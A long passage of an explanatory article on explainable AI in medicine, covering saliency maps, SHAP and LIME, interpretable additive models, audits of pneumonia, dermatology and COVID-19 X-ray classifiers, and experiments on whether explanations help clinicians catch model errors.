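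Even a perfect score on this comparison would show only that the explanation is plausible. A map that misses the tumour may accurately show that the model used other parts of the scan. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. It identified about 95 percent of pituitary tumours correctly, but the strongest point of the map lay inside the tumour in only 7 percent of those scans. The Grad-CAM maps may have been wrong, but earlier research on the same scans had shown that a model can predict the tumour type from other parts of the image, partly because the scans show different slices of the head for different tumour types.

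### Hiding what the map marks

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. Researchers hide the most strongly marked part of the image, then the next, and record the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

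Akter and colleagues used these tests to compare their network with a second version, trained so that its Grad-CAM map would move with the image when they flipped or cropped it. The second version's maps matched the tumours better, with the strongest point inside the outline in 36 percent of scans, up from 27 percent. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both versions. The maps were therefore more plausible but not consistently more faithful. The conflict was sharper in Qiu's study, where a new method combined a classifier's map with a second map of unusual-looking areas. It matched radiologists' boxes better than Grad-CAM did, but when Qiu tested three methods by covering parts of the image, it was the least faithful.

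Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers hide a region. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier. When they painted regions black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 for deletion, hardly better than the 0.355 for hiding regions at random. When they made the network ignore the regions instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random hiding 0.512. The network wasn't trained on images with black patches, so the patches probably lower its confidence wherever they are. The ranking of the methods also changed. The classifier was right in only 57 percent of cases, so the ranking may not carry over to better models, but its dependence on how regions are hidden is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a method as faithful.

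Models that answer questions about images often come with attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave to each part of the picture. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered small patches of chest X-rays to see which ones changed the answer. In the models that used the image, including versions of Google's MedGemma, attention had a weak negative correlation (−0.05 to −0.17) with the patches that mattered. Another model had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so an attention map could explain very little about its answers. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also found that existing methods often miss the evidence behind an answer. It reports more faithful results from a new method that tests the effect of whole anatomical regions,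 which suggests that some of the failure can be fixed.

A faithful map may still not help a doctor to find errors. In the conventional network that Chapagai and colleagues used, Grad-CAM is tied exactly to the score. Before the software deletes the negative values, the map satisfies

Σ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

where M(u,v) is the value in one cell, H and W are the height and width of the grid, z is the raw score for the finding and b is a constant. The map spreads the model's own score over the picture. But a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, and this evidence usually lies inside the chest, just as it does when the model is right.

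Chapagai and colleagues found that 56.6 percent of the network's positive findings at two hospitals in Vietnam were false. When they kept only the half with the highest confidence, the share of false findings fell to 42.1 percent. Keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3 percent. At the hospital where the network had been trained, selecting findings by their maps in this way raised the share slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 percent. They measured only how concentrated the maps were on the chest, and a radiologist might notice subtler signs of error.

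### Why two methods explain the same output differently

Two correctly computed explanations can differ because their methods compare the patient with different things. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the main alternative to SHAP, creates many slightly altered versions of the patient's data, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Versions closer to the real patient's data count for more.

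In the earlier sepsis example, this choice changes the values LIME gives. The model estimated a risk of 10 percent at baseline, 20 percent with only the patient's lactate, 15 percent with only age, and 35 percent with both. If LIME counts all four versions equally, it gives lactate 15 percentage points and age 10, the same as SHAP. If it gives almost no weight to the baseline version, which is furthest from the patient, it gives lactate 20 points and age 15. These add up to 35 points, although the risk rose by only 25. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that LIME's values need not add up to the difference from the baseline, so a reader can't easily check whether they are complete.

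The methods can also give different answers about what matters most. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises with lactate up to a level of 4 and then stays flat, and the patient's level is 6. A method that tests only levels between 5 and 7 will show no effect from lactate. SHAP might compare the patient with others whose level is 1, and would then give lactate a long bar. Both descriptions are true of the model, but a doctor who sees only one may draw the wrong conclusion about what would lower the score.

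LIME's results also vary by chance, because it picks the altered versions at random. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran it 20 times for each case to get stable results. Repetition doesn't remove the systematic differences between methods, though. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly three methods concentrated on the chest. For the conventional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, and LIME agreed poorly with both. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method is faithful just because another one agrees with it.

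### Insulin explanations fitted to medical knowledge

When methods disagree, the explanation that makes the most medical sense may not be the one that shows what the model did. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds medical knowledge into the explanations of a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used the network since December 2022. SHAP showed no significant link between the patient's age and the dose, and Integrated Gradients showed none for kidney function. He and colleagues treated these results as faults in the explanations, since both factors matter medically. But the network may have given these factors little weight, in which case the explanations were right and the network was at fault.

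The new method estimates the effect of each input and each pair of inputs. It does so by choosing the list of effects α that minimises

Σₘ wₘ(⟨α, xₘ⟩ − yₘ)² + Σₖ λₖCₖ(α)

The published formula omits the square, which a least-squares fit needs. Each xₘ is a version of the patient's record with some inputs replaced. For that version, yₘ is the dose the network recommends and ⟨α, xₘ⟩ is the dose the explanation predicts. The weight wₘ depends on how many inputs were replaced. The first sum is small if the explanation predicts doses close to the network's. In the second sum, Cₖ is a penalty for breaking the kth medical rule, and λₖ sets how much that penalty counts.

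Three experts judged the explanations against clinical guidelines, and engineers adjusted the penalties until the experts agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 to 3 units the previous day, and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. This combination should favour a higher dose, but the original explanation showed it lowering the dose. The final version showed it raising the dose. The penalties apply only to the explanation, so the network and its recommendation stayed the same.

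A simplified example shows how such tuning could hide a flaw. Suppose the network lowers the dose by 2 units when it should raise it. With a single effect α, the fit term is (α + 2)². Without a penalty, the best explanation is α = −2, which would alert the doctor. A penalty of λ times the size of any negative effect moves the best value to −1 when λ = 2 and to 0 when λ = 4. At 0, the warning disappears from the screen, but the network still lowers the dose by 2 units.

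He and colleagues could have checked for this by reporting how well the explanations reproduced the network's doses before and after tuning, but their article gives no such figure. In the closest test they reported, they shuffled the values of each input and recorded the effect on the network's predictions. This confirmed that earlier insulin doses were influential overall, but it can't show whether the explanation for a particular patient is faithful.

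The penalties changed the explanations a great deal. In the main group of patients, the share of blood glucose entries that referred to the reading most relevant to the insulin dose rose from 30.9 to 65.4 percent. This may have made the explanations only slightly less faithful to the network. Many inputs in a patient's record rise and fall together, so several different lists of effects may fit the network almost equally well, and the penalties may have just selected the most sensible of them. But without a measure of fit, we can't tell how much of the change made the explanations less faithful.

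The expert evaluation also can't show whether the explanations reflect what the model actually did. Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. They judged 74.3 percent of the final items fully correct, compared with 52.5 percent of the original ones. "Correct" meant consistent with guidelines and clinical experience, which is what the penalties encouraged.

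He and colleagues then asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 patients and compared their choices with those of an expert panel.

| | Average error (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose only | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, became significantly more accurate with the full system than without AI. The senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose too. The improvement in accuracy from adding explanations to the dose was not statistically significant, so the results don't fully support He and colleagues' suggestion that explanations may be indispensable in some settings. All the clinicians also went through the three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases again.

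In ten further cases, the clinicians received the AI's dose with an explanation that they didn't know was faulty. He and colleagues had shuffled the inputs and their effects, and experts had removed any combination that could be medically plausible. The system's benefit, measured by accuracy and confidence together, shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that the content of the explanations influenced the clinicians, though ten cases are few. The experiment covered only explanations that contradict medical knowledge. An explanation that agrees with medical knowledge but misrepresents the network would be harder to notice, and the tuning could produce such explanations.

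### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use inherently interpretable models, whose calculations people can read. A typical example is a score that adds a few points for each risk factor. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the central argument. A completely faithful separate explanation would be equivalent to the original model, which would then no longer be a black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, or at least leave something out. An approximation might still be good enough if it is accurate for the patients a doctor treats, but somebody has to measure that accuracy.

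In the insulin system, Rudin's approach would mean putting the medical rules into the dosing model. If the rules then changed the effect of rising glucose from negative to positive, the recommended dose would also change, and doctors could test the new dose on patient records. The system's developers, He and colleagues, chose a neural network because simple models may perform worse on complex problems. Rudin disputes that they usually do worse on data in tables, where each input already has a meaning. The insulin article reports no comparison with an interpretable model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the hospital would have lost by using one.

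When the inputs are the pixels of an image, prototype models are the usual compromise, and they aren't necessarily less accurate. Qiu cites one for chest X-rays with an average AUROC of 0.828, compared with about 0.806 for ordinary networks of the same type. However, this model compares patches using features from a 121-layer network, and a radiologist can't read that part of the calculation.

A text model simple enough for a doctor to read in full might give each word a fixed weight. It can't distinguish "chest pain, no fever" from "fever, no chest pain", because the two notes contain the same words. Adding weights for pairs of words would help with this example, but clinical notes also mention relatives, earlier illnesses and diagnoses already ruled out, and covering all of these would soon make the list of weights too long to read. Language models handle these distinctions well, but they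 use billions of learned numbers that a doctor can't interpret.

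## What do experts find when they have time for a full audit?

In an audit, doctors and engineers examine a model's behaviour across many cases, without the pressure of treating a patient. The strongest evidence that expert inspection works comes from these audits, which have exposed dangerous faults in models that looked accurate.

### Why a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. But a less accurate method that produces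 readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than others.

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was true of the patients in the data. People with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had kept their death rate low.

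The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression because they could read every weight and change the one for asthma.

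An accuracy test would not have exposed this fault. A model that treats asthma as protective predicts deaths well wherever hospitals send asthma patients to intensive care, and correcting it may lower its score. The harm begins only when the model influences who gets treatment. Only someone who saw the rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma could foresee that harm. In conference slides, Caruana (2017) argued that even an AUROC of 0.95 on data from a million patients doesn't make a model safe unless an expert can understand and edit it.

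### Models built from curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model, a type of inherently interpretable model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the points that the curve for input j adds for this patient's value. If the baseline is −2.2 and every curve adds zero, the risk is 10 percent. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 points, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds a point or more. If the fever adds exactly one point, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30 percent.

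These points are the model's own calculation, unlike the bars of an attribution chart, so a doctor can read off how the score would change if the fever fell. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, shown as small heat maps. On these data, at least, making the model readable did not make it less accurate. The full model, with 56 terms, had an AUROC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a much less readable method.

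The asthma pattern was visible in the second graph. Two more graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before changing anything. The heart rate curve revealed a problem with the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The dataset gave 91 percent of patients a heart rate of zero, a code for a heart rate that was normal or had not been measured.

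Other features of the curves, such as the jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, were harder to interpret. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating very old patients differently, or chance. A knowledgeable reader can think of a reason for almost any jump, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the jump is real. The curves describe correlations, and some would change shape if the developers added or removed an input and retrained the model.

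Some models are also too large for anyone to audit by reading them from beginning to end. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms. They examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### Letting doctors edit the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets users flatten, smooth or redraw the curves of an additive model. Two physicians on the research team used it to correct a pneumonia model and a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis.

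The sepsis model gave children with a temperature of about 96 °F (35.6 °C) a higher risk than slightly colder children. The physician knew of no physiological reason for this and smoothed out the peak. The physician also flattened a dip in risk between 103 and 104 °F, which may have arisen because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said. The physician rejected a straight line for breathing rate because it would have erased a plateau at moderately fast rates. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis.

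In the pneumonia model, the team removed the effect of asthma, so that patients with asthma now count as average. They also raised the risk for patients over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as people 30 years younger. The second edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, because it caused false alarms for two of the 28 patients it affected. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

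Some of these edits reflect a preference for caution as well as medical knowledge. The physician raised the predicted sepsis risk for very low blood pressure readings, although many of them are probably measurement errors, because missing sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening. Experts often can't tell from the data whether an edit is right. Most of the asthma patients received intensive care, so the dataset can't show how dangerous pneumonia would have been for them without it. Wang and colleagues describe the average value as a conservative first step, since the true risk may well be higher.

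An expert who can edit a model to remove a fault can also introduce one. GAM Changer records every edit, lets users reverse it and shows its effect on subgroups, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features don't prevent biased or malicious changes. When seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model, they disagreed about whether to change the same part of a curve. One worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want". However, a hospital can test the effects of editing a curve because the edit changes the model's predictions, which the adjustments to the insulin explanations did not.

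### Auditing skin cancer classifiers with altered pictures

An image classifier has no curves to read, so auditors change the picture and observe the output. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, did this with five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. They trained image generators for each classifier. A generator receives a photograph and a target, such as a melanoma score between 0.9 and 1, and redraws the photograph to reach that score. During training, it learns to satisfy three conditions:

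- A second network, which tries to spot generated pictures, can't distinguish the new picture from a real photograph.
- The classifier gives the new picture the target score.
- The generator can turn the new picture back into something close to the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

For each photograph, the auditors compared a version that the classifier labelled benign with one that it labelled malignant. If the malignant version has a darker mole and pinker skin, both changes probably made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma. This inference works only if the generator doesn't change features that have no effect on the classifier. In an earlier form of the method, the second network compared generated "malignant" pictures with real photographs that the classifier labelled malignant. If many of those photographs included a ruler, the generator could have learned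 to add rulers even if they had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the generated pictures with real photographs of every kind.

Two dermatologists examined pairs made from 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers. They didn't know which classifier a pair belonged to or which picture the classifier had called malignant. At first they described the differences in their own words. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into named features that the dermatologists could select for later pairs. The dermatologists could still add new features, so they could report things nobody had expected.

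| Classifier | Features dermatologists also use | Features of doubtful relevance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model | Darker lesion, irregular pigment network | Pinker images look more benign |
| ModelDerm 2018, an academic model | Darker lesion, but only in ordinary photographs | More textured skin looks more benign |
| Scanoma, a phone app | Darker lesion, irregular pigment network | Pinker images look more malignant, textured skin more benign |
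| Smart Skin Cancer Detection, a phone app | Darker lesion, irregular pigment network | Darker surrounding skin looks more malignant |
| SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of a competition winner | Darker lesion, blue-white veil | Darker surrounding skin looks more malignant, and the image's brightness and colour temperature matter |

All five classifiers were sensitive to darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs. The effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, whose developers had trained it only on images of light skin. The generated pictures don't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone itself or to poor lighting. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less well.

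DeGrave and colleagues checked one of the findings without the generators by shifting the colours of 20,260 skin images and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The team couldn't check most other features this way, because no available software could reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

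The auditors could say less about why the classifiers had learned these features. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the senior author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier may have learned to associate hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training set were on hairy skin. But in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, the auditors found that hair usually made the classifiers more likely to rate a lesion as benign. Hair pushed the rating towards melanoma only in some ordinary photographs. The doctors in the asthma case knew how hospitals had treated the patients, but these auditors could only guess what was in the training data.

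The audit also didn't show which classifier deserved the most trust. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma, but other classifiers diagnosed real lesions more accurately. None performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 photographs with diverse skin tones and many rare conditions. A classifier can use medically sensible features and still weigh them badly. It may also rely on patterns that dermatologists have no words for, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss these.

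### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), an earlier audit from the same group, found that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts, which are features that accompany a diagnosis in the training data but aren't signs of the disease. Many developers had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so a model could use any consistent difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

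*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the tests in detail. The main model for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from its training sources, but only 0.76 on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The team then swapped these letters between an X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect.

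Several developers of earlier models had also looked at saliency maps. They each published one to three maps and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used similar maps but examined many more images, and they tested their suspicions by altering the X-rays.

Cropping the letters out of the images didn't improve the model's results on outside images, probably because it could use other differences instead. But a model trained on infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for a model trained on about 20 times as many images from less closely matched sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found differences in sharpness and contrast that models could exploit in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.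 This suggests that medical expertise is also useful when assembling training data.

External validation exposed the drop in accuracy, but it can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. The team showed that models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, with AUROCs above 0.94. If more of the infected patients are men in both the old and the new hospitals, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. Inspection can find faults like this that external validation misses.

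### Naming the features inside pathology models

More recent studies examine the numbers inside a network. A pathology model represents each small patch of tissue as a list of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts this list into a larger set of features and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from those features. Only a few features are active for any one patch. Some features correspond to structures a pathologist would recognise.

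Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, applied this to prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the way the glands grow. Their autoencoder produced 2,048 features. They trained it further on tissue samples in which groups of three pathologists had outlined growth patterns, such as sieve-like glands. They named the 69 features that predicted these outlines. They then set the named features for one grade of growth pattern to zero and ran the grading network again. Depending on the grade, 49 to 98 percent of its predictions disappeared. Removing random sets of other features, matched in number and activity, had less effect, so the network did depend on the named features.

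This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible heat map, but it covers only part of the model. The grading network also receives the other 1,979 features, which are unnamed. The pathologists supplied the categories in advance and did not inspect each feature, so unlike the dermatologists who reported pink skin, they had no opportunity to report anything unexpected. If the network responded to a scanner artefact, the feature responsible would most likely be among the unnamed ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues also cite research showing that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can find different features.

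Other studies automate the naming. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used Google's MedGemma to name the features of a chest X-ray model, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for a similar purpose. Automated naming can cover thousands of features, but someone still has to check the names. *CLEAR-HPV* (2026), which groups tissue patterns inside a model that detects a cancer-related virus, leaves the naming to experts.

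*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) compares explanations of whole-slide classifiers with descriptions that pathologists had curated for seven tasks. A method that spread its explanation over many concepts did no better than chance, while one that selected a few recovered much of the known anatomy. However, agreement with the pathologists' descriptions shows only that an explanation is plausible.

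*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) extended counterfactual images to whole microscope slides. Six pathologists compared the new method's images with those of earlier methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether the altered tissue looked realistic and matched the intended diagnosis, and preferred the new method's images in 91.7 percent of comparisons. They did not use the images to look for faults in a model, so the study shows that the tool is ready for such an audit but not what an audit would find.

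### What the auditors had that a doctor at the bedside lacks

Experiments at the bedside, or in simulations of it, test doctors under very different conditions. The auditors had four advantages:

- They saw many cases. If a shortcut is visible in one case out of ten, someone who checks three cases has a 73 percent chance of missing it. Someone who checks 100 will almost certainly see it.
- They controlled the inputs. They could change the letters on an X-ray and leave the lungs alone, whereas a doctor usually has one scan of the patient and one output.
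- They could compare models. Pink skin can't be evidence both for and against melanoma in the same photograph, so the opposite reactions of DeepDerm and Scanoma were suspicious. A doctor who used only one of them might have thought of a medical reason for its reaction.
- They had time. The dermatologists needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs of pictures, so the 960 pairs would have taken each of them about 24 hours. Each of the ten image generators took between a week and a month to train.

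The dermatology auditors also needed complete copies of the models, and the developers of some other prominent systems declined to provide them.

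## Do explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes?

A doctor at the bedside may have a minute to judge one output, whereas an auditor can spend weeks altering images to find a fault. Researchers test whether explanations help under these conditions by giving clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice and comparing their decisions with and without explanations. Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases and no patient is at risk.

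If explanations help doctors check a model, doctors should reject more of its wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a doctor follows 80 percent of the model's right advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice. With explanations, those figures rise to 90 and 70 percent. If the model is right in 80 percent of cases, the doctor's accuracy rises from 72 to 78 percent, although the doctor now catches fewer mistakes. If the model is right in 40 percent of cases, the doctor's accuracy falls from 56 to 54 percent. The explanations have made the doctor more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, which raises accuracy as long as the model is right more than half the time.

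### Respiratory failure and deliberately biased models

The best-known experiment of this type used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, had caused the failure.

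Participants judged two cases alone, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the standard model provided the predictions for the other two diseases.

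Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the model's predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well. These 457 are the participants who completed at least one case, and the registration gives the same total. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the number as 572 without explaining what it counts.

| | Accuracy (percent) | Change from baseline, in points (95 percent confidence interval) |
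|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0 | |
| Standard model | 75.9 | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4 | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7 | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9 | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased models, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points. They may have undone more than half the damage or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly didn't undo all of it. Their 1.5-point benefit with the standard model is also uncertain, because the intervals with and without the maps overlap by about two thirds.

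On these estimates, clinicians without heat maps would gain from using the AI as long as fewer than about 20 percent of its predictions were biased in this way. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33 percent. The difference may be due to chance, but either way the value of the AI depends far more on how often it is biased than on whether it comes with heat maps.

The failure surprised the researchers, because they had tried to make the biased models easy to catch. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps were "completely focused on areas of the chest X-rays unrelated to the clinical condition". Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from a model that the researchers had trained to recognise age and whose output they presented as a prediction of pneumonia. The map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density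 indicates a patient's age, and not the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

To catch this error, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay outside the lungs and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Knowing that a model can confuse age with disease would have helped, but 66.7 percent of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Each participant also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. The ordinary predictions for the other two diseases may have made the whole output look sensible.

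The biased models mostly lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This is expected of models that overpredict a disease. A clinician who accepts a false prediction of pneumonia may treat the patient for it and stop looking for the real cause.

Jabbour and colleagues ran the experiment online with fairly young participants, whose median age was 34. Radiologists might have read the heat maps better, but in many hospitals the treating clinicians have to act on a prediction. An accompanying editorial, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warns that time pressure would probably make such errors more common in practice. The experiment ended in January 2023, but heat maps still dominated the medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues collected up to November 2025.

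### Boxes and typical images on chest X-rays

A clear box around an abnormality is easier to read than a blurred heat map. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. The physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could accept, modify or reject.

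The researchers randomly chose whether each physician saw what they classed as a local or a global explanation. The local explanation was a box around the region that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

| | Accuracy with boxes (percent) | Accuracy with typical images (percent) |
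|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong advice | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Physicians with boxes made better use of correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, especially as each physician saw only two such cases. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds compared with 23 for those without.

The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure of what they called simple trust, which is high when a physician quickly adopts the AI's diagnosis. The boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. But physicians who saw boxes were no more confident in their diagnoses and didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful, so a survey would have missed the boxes' influence.

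When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong too. The physicians didn't record their own diagnoses before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many of these errors came from over-reliance and how many would have happened anyway. Some cases were hard even with correct advice. When the AI correctly pointed out a broken rib, only 46 percent of the physicians with typical images and 64 percent of those with boxes gave the right diagnosis.

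The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the boxes made physicians more accepting of the advice or the typical images made them more hesitant. Radiologists had prepared all the explanations by hand to imitate a high-performing system. The wrong advice therefore probably came with tidy, sensible-looking boxes that gave physicians little reason for suspicion.

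Another experiment suggests that adding detail to such displays doesn't solve the problem. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical information about the finding reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues, who describe the study, left it out of their main analysis because its explanations were also hand-designed.

### Text against heat maps

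The quality of explanations varies in real systems. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured that quality and tested how it affects clinicians. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, the finding with a Grad-CAM heat map, the finding with a short written explanation, and the finding with both.

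The participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the predictions. Kayser and colleagues selected the images so that 70 percent of its suggestions were right. After the classifier chose a finding, a language component trained on radiology reports wrote the text to support it.

Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. This rating doesn't measure whether the explanation was faithful to the classifier or whether the advice was right. For example, a text may accurately describe a shadow in the lung but attribute it to bleeding when the patient has pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating and by whether the advice was right, which gave four combinations.

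| | Explanation rated high | Explanation rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing: the explanation supports good advice | Confusing: the explanation casts doubt on good advice |
| Wrong advice | Misleading: the explanation lends support to a mistake | Revealing: the explanation gives the mistake away |

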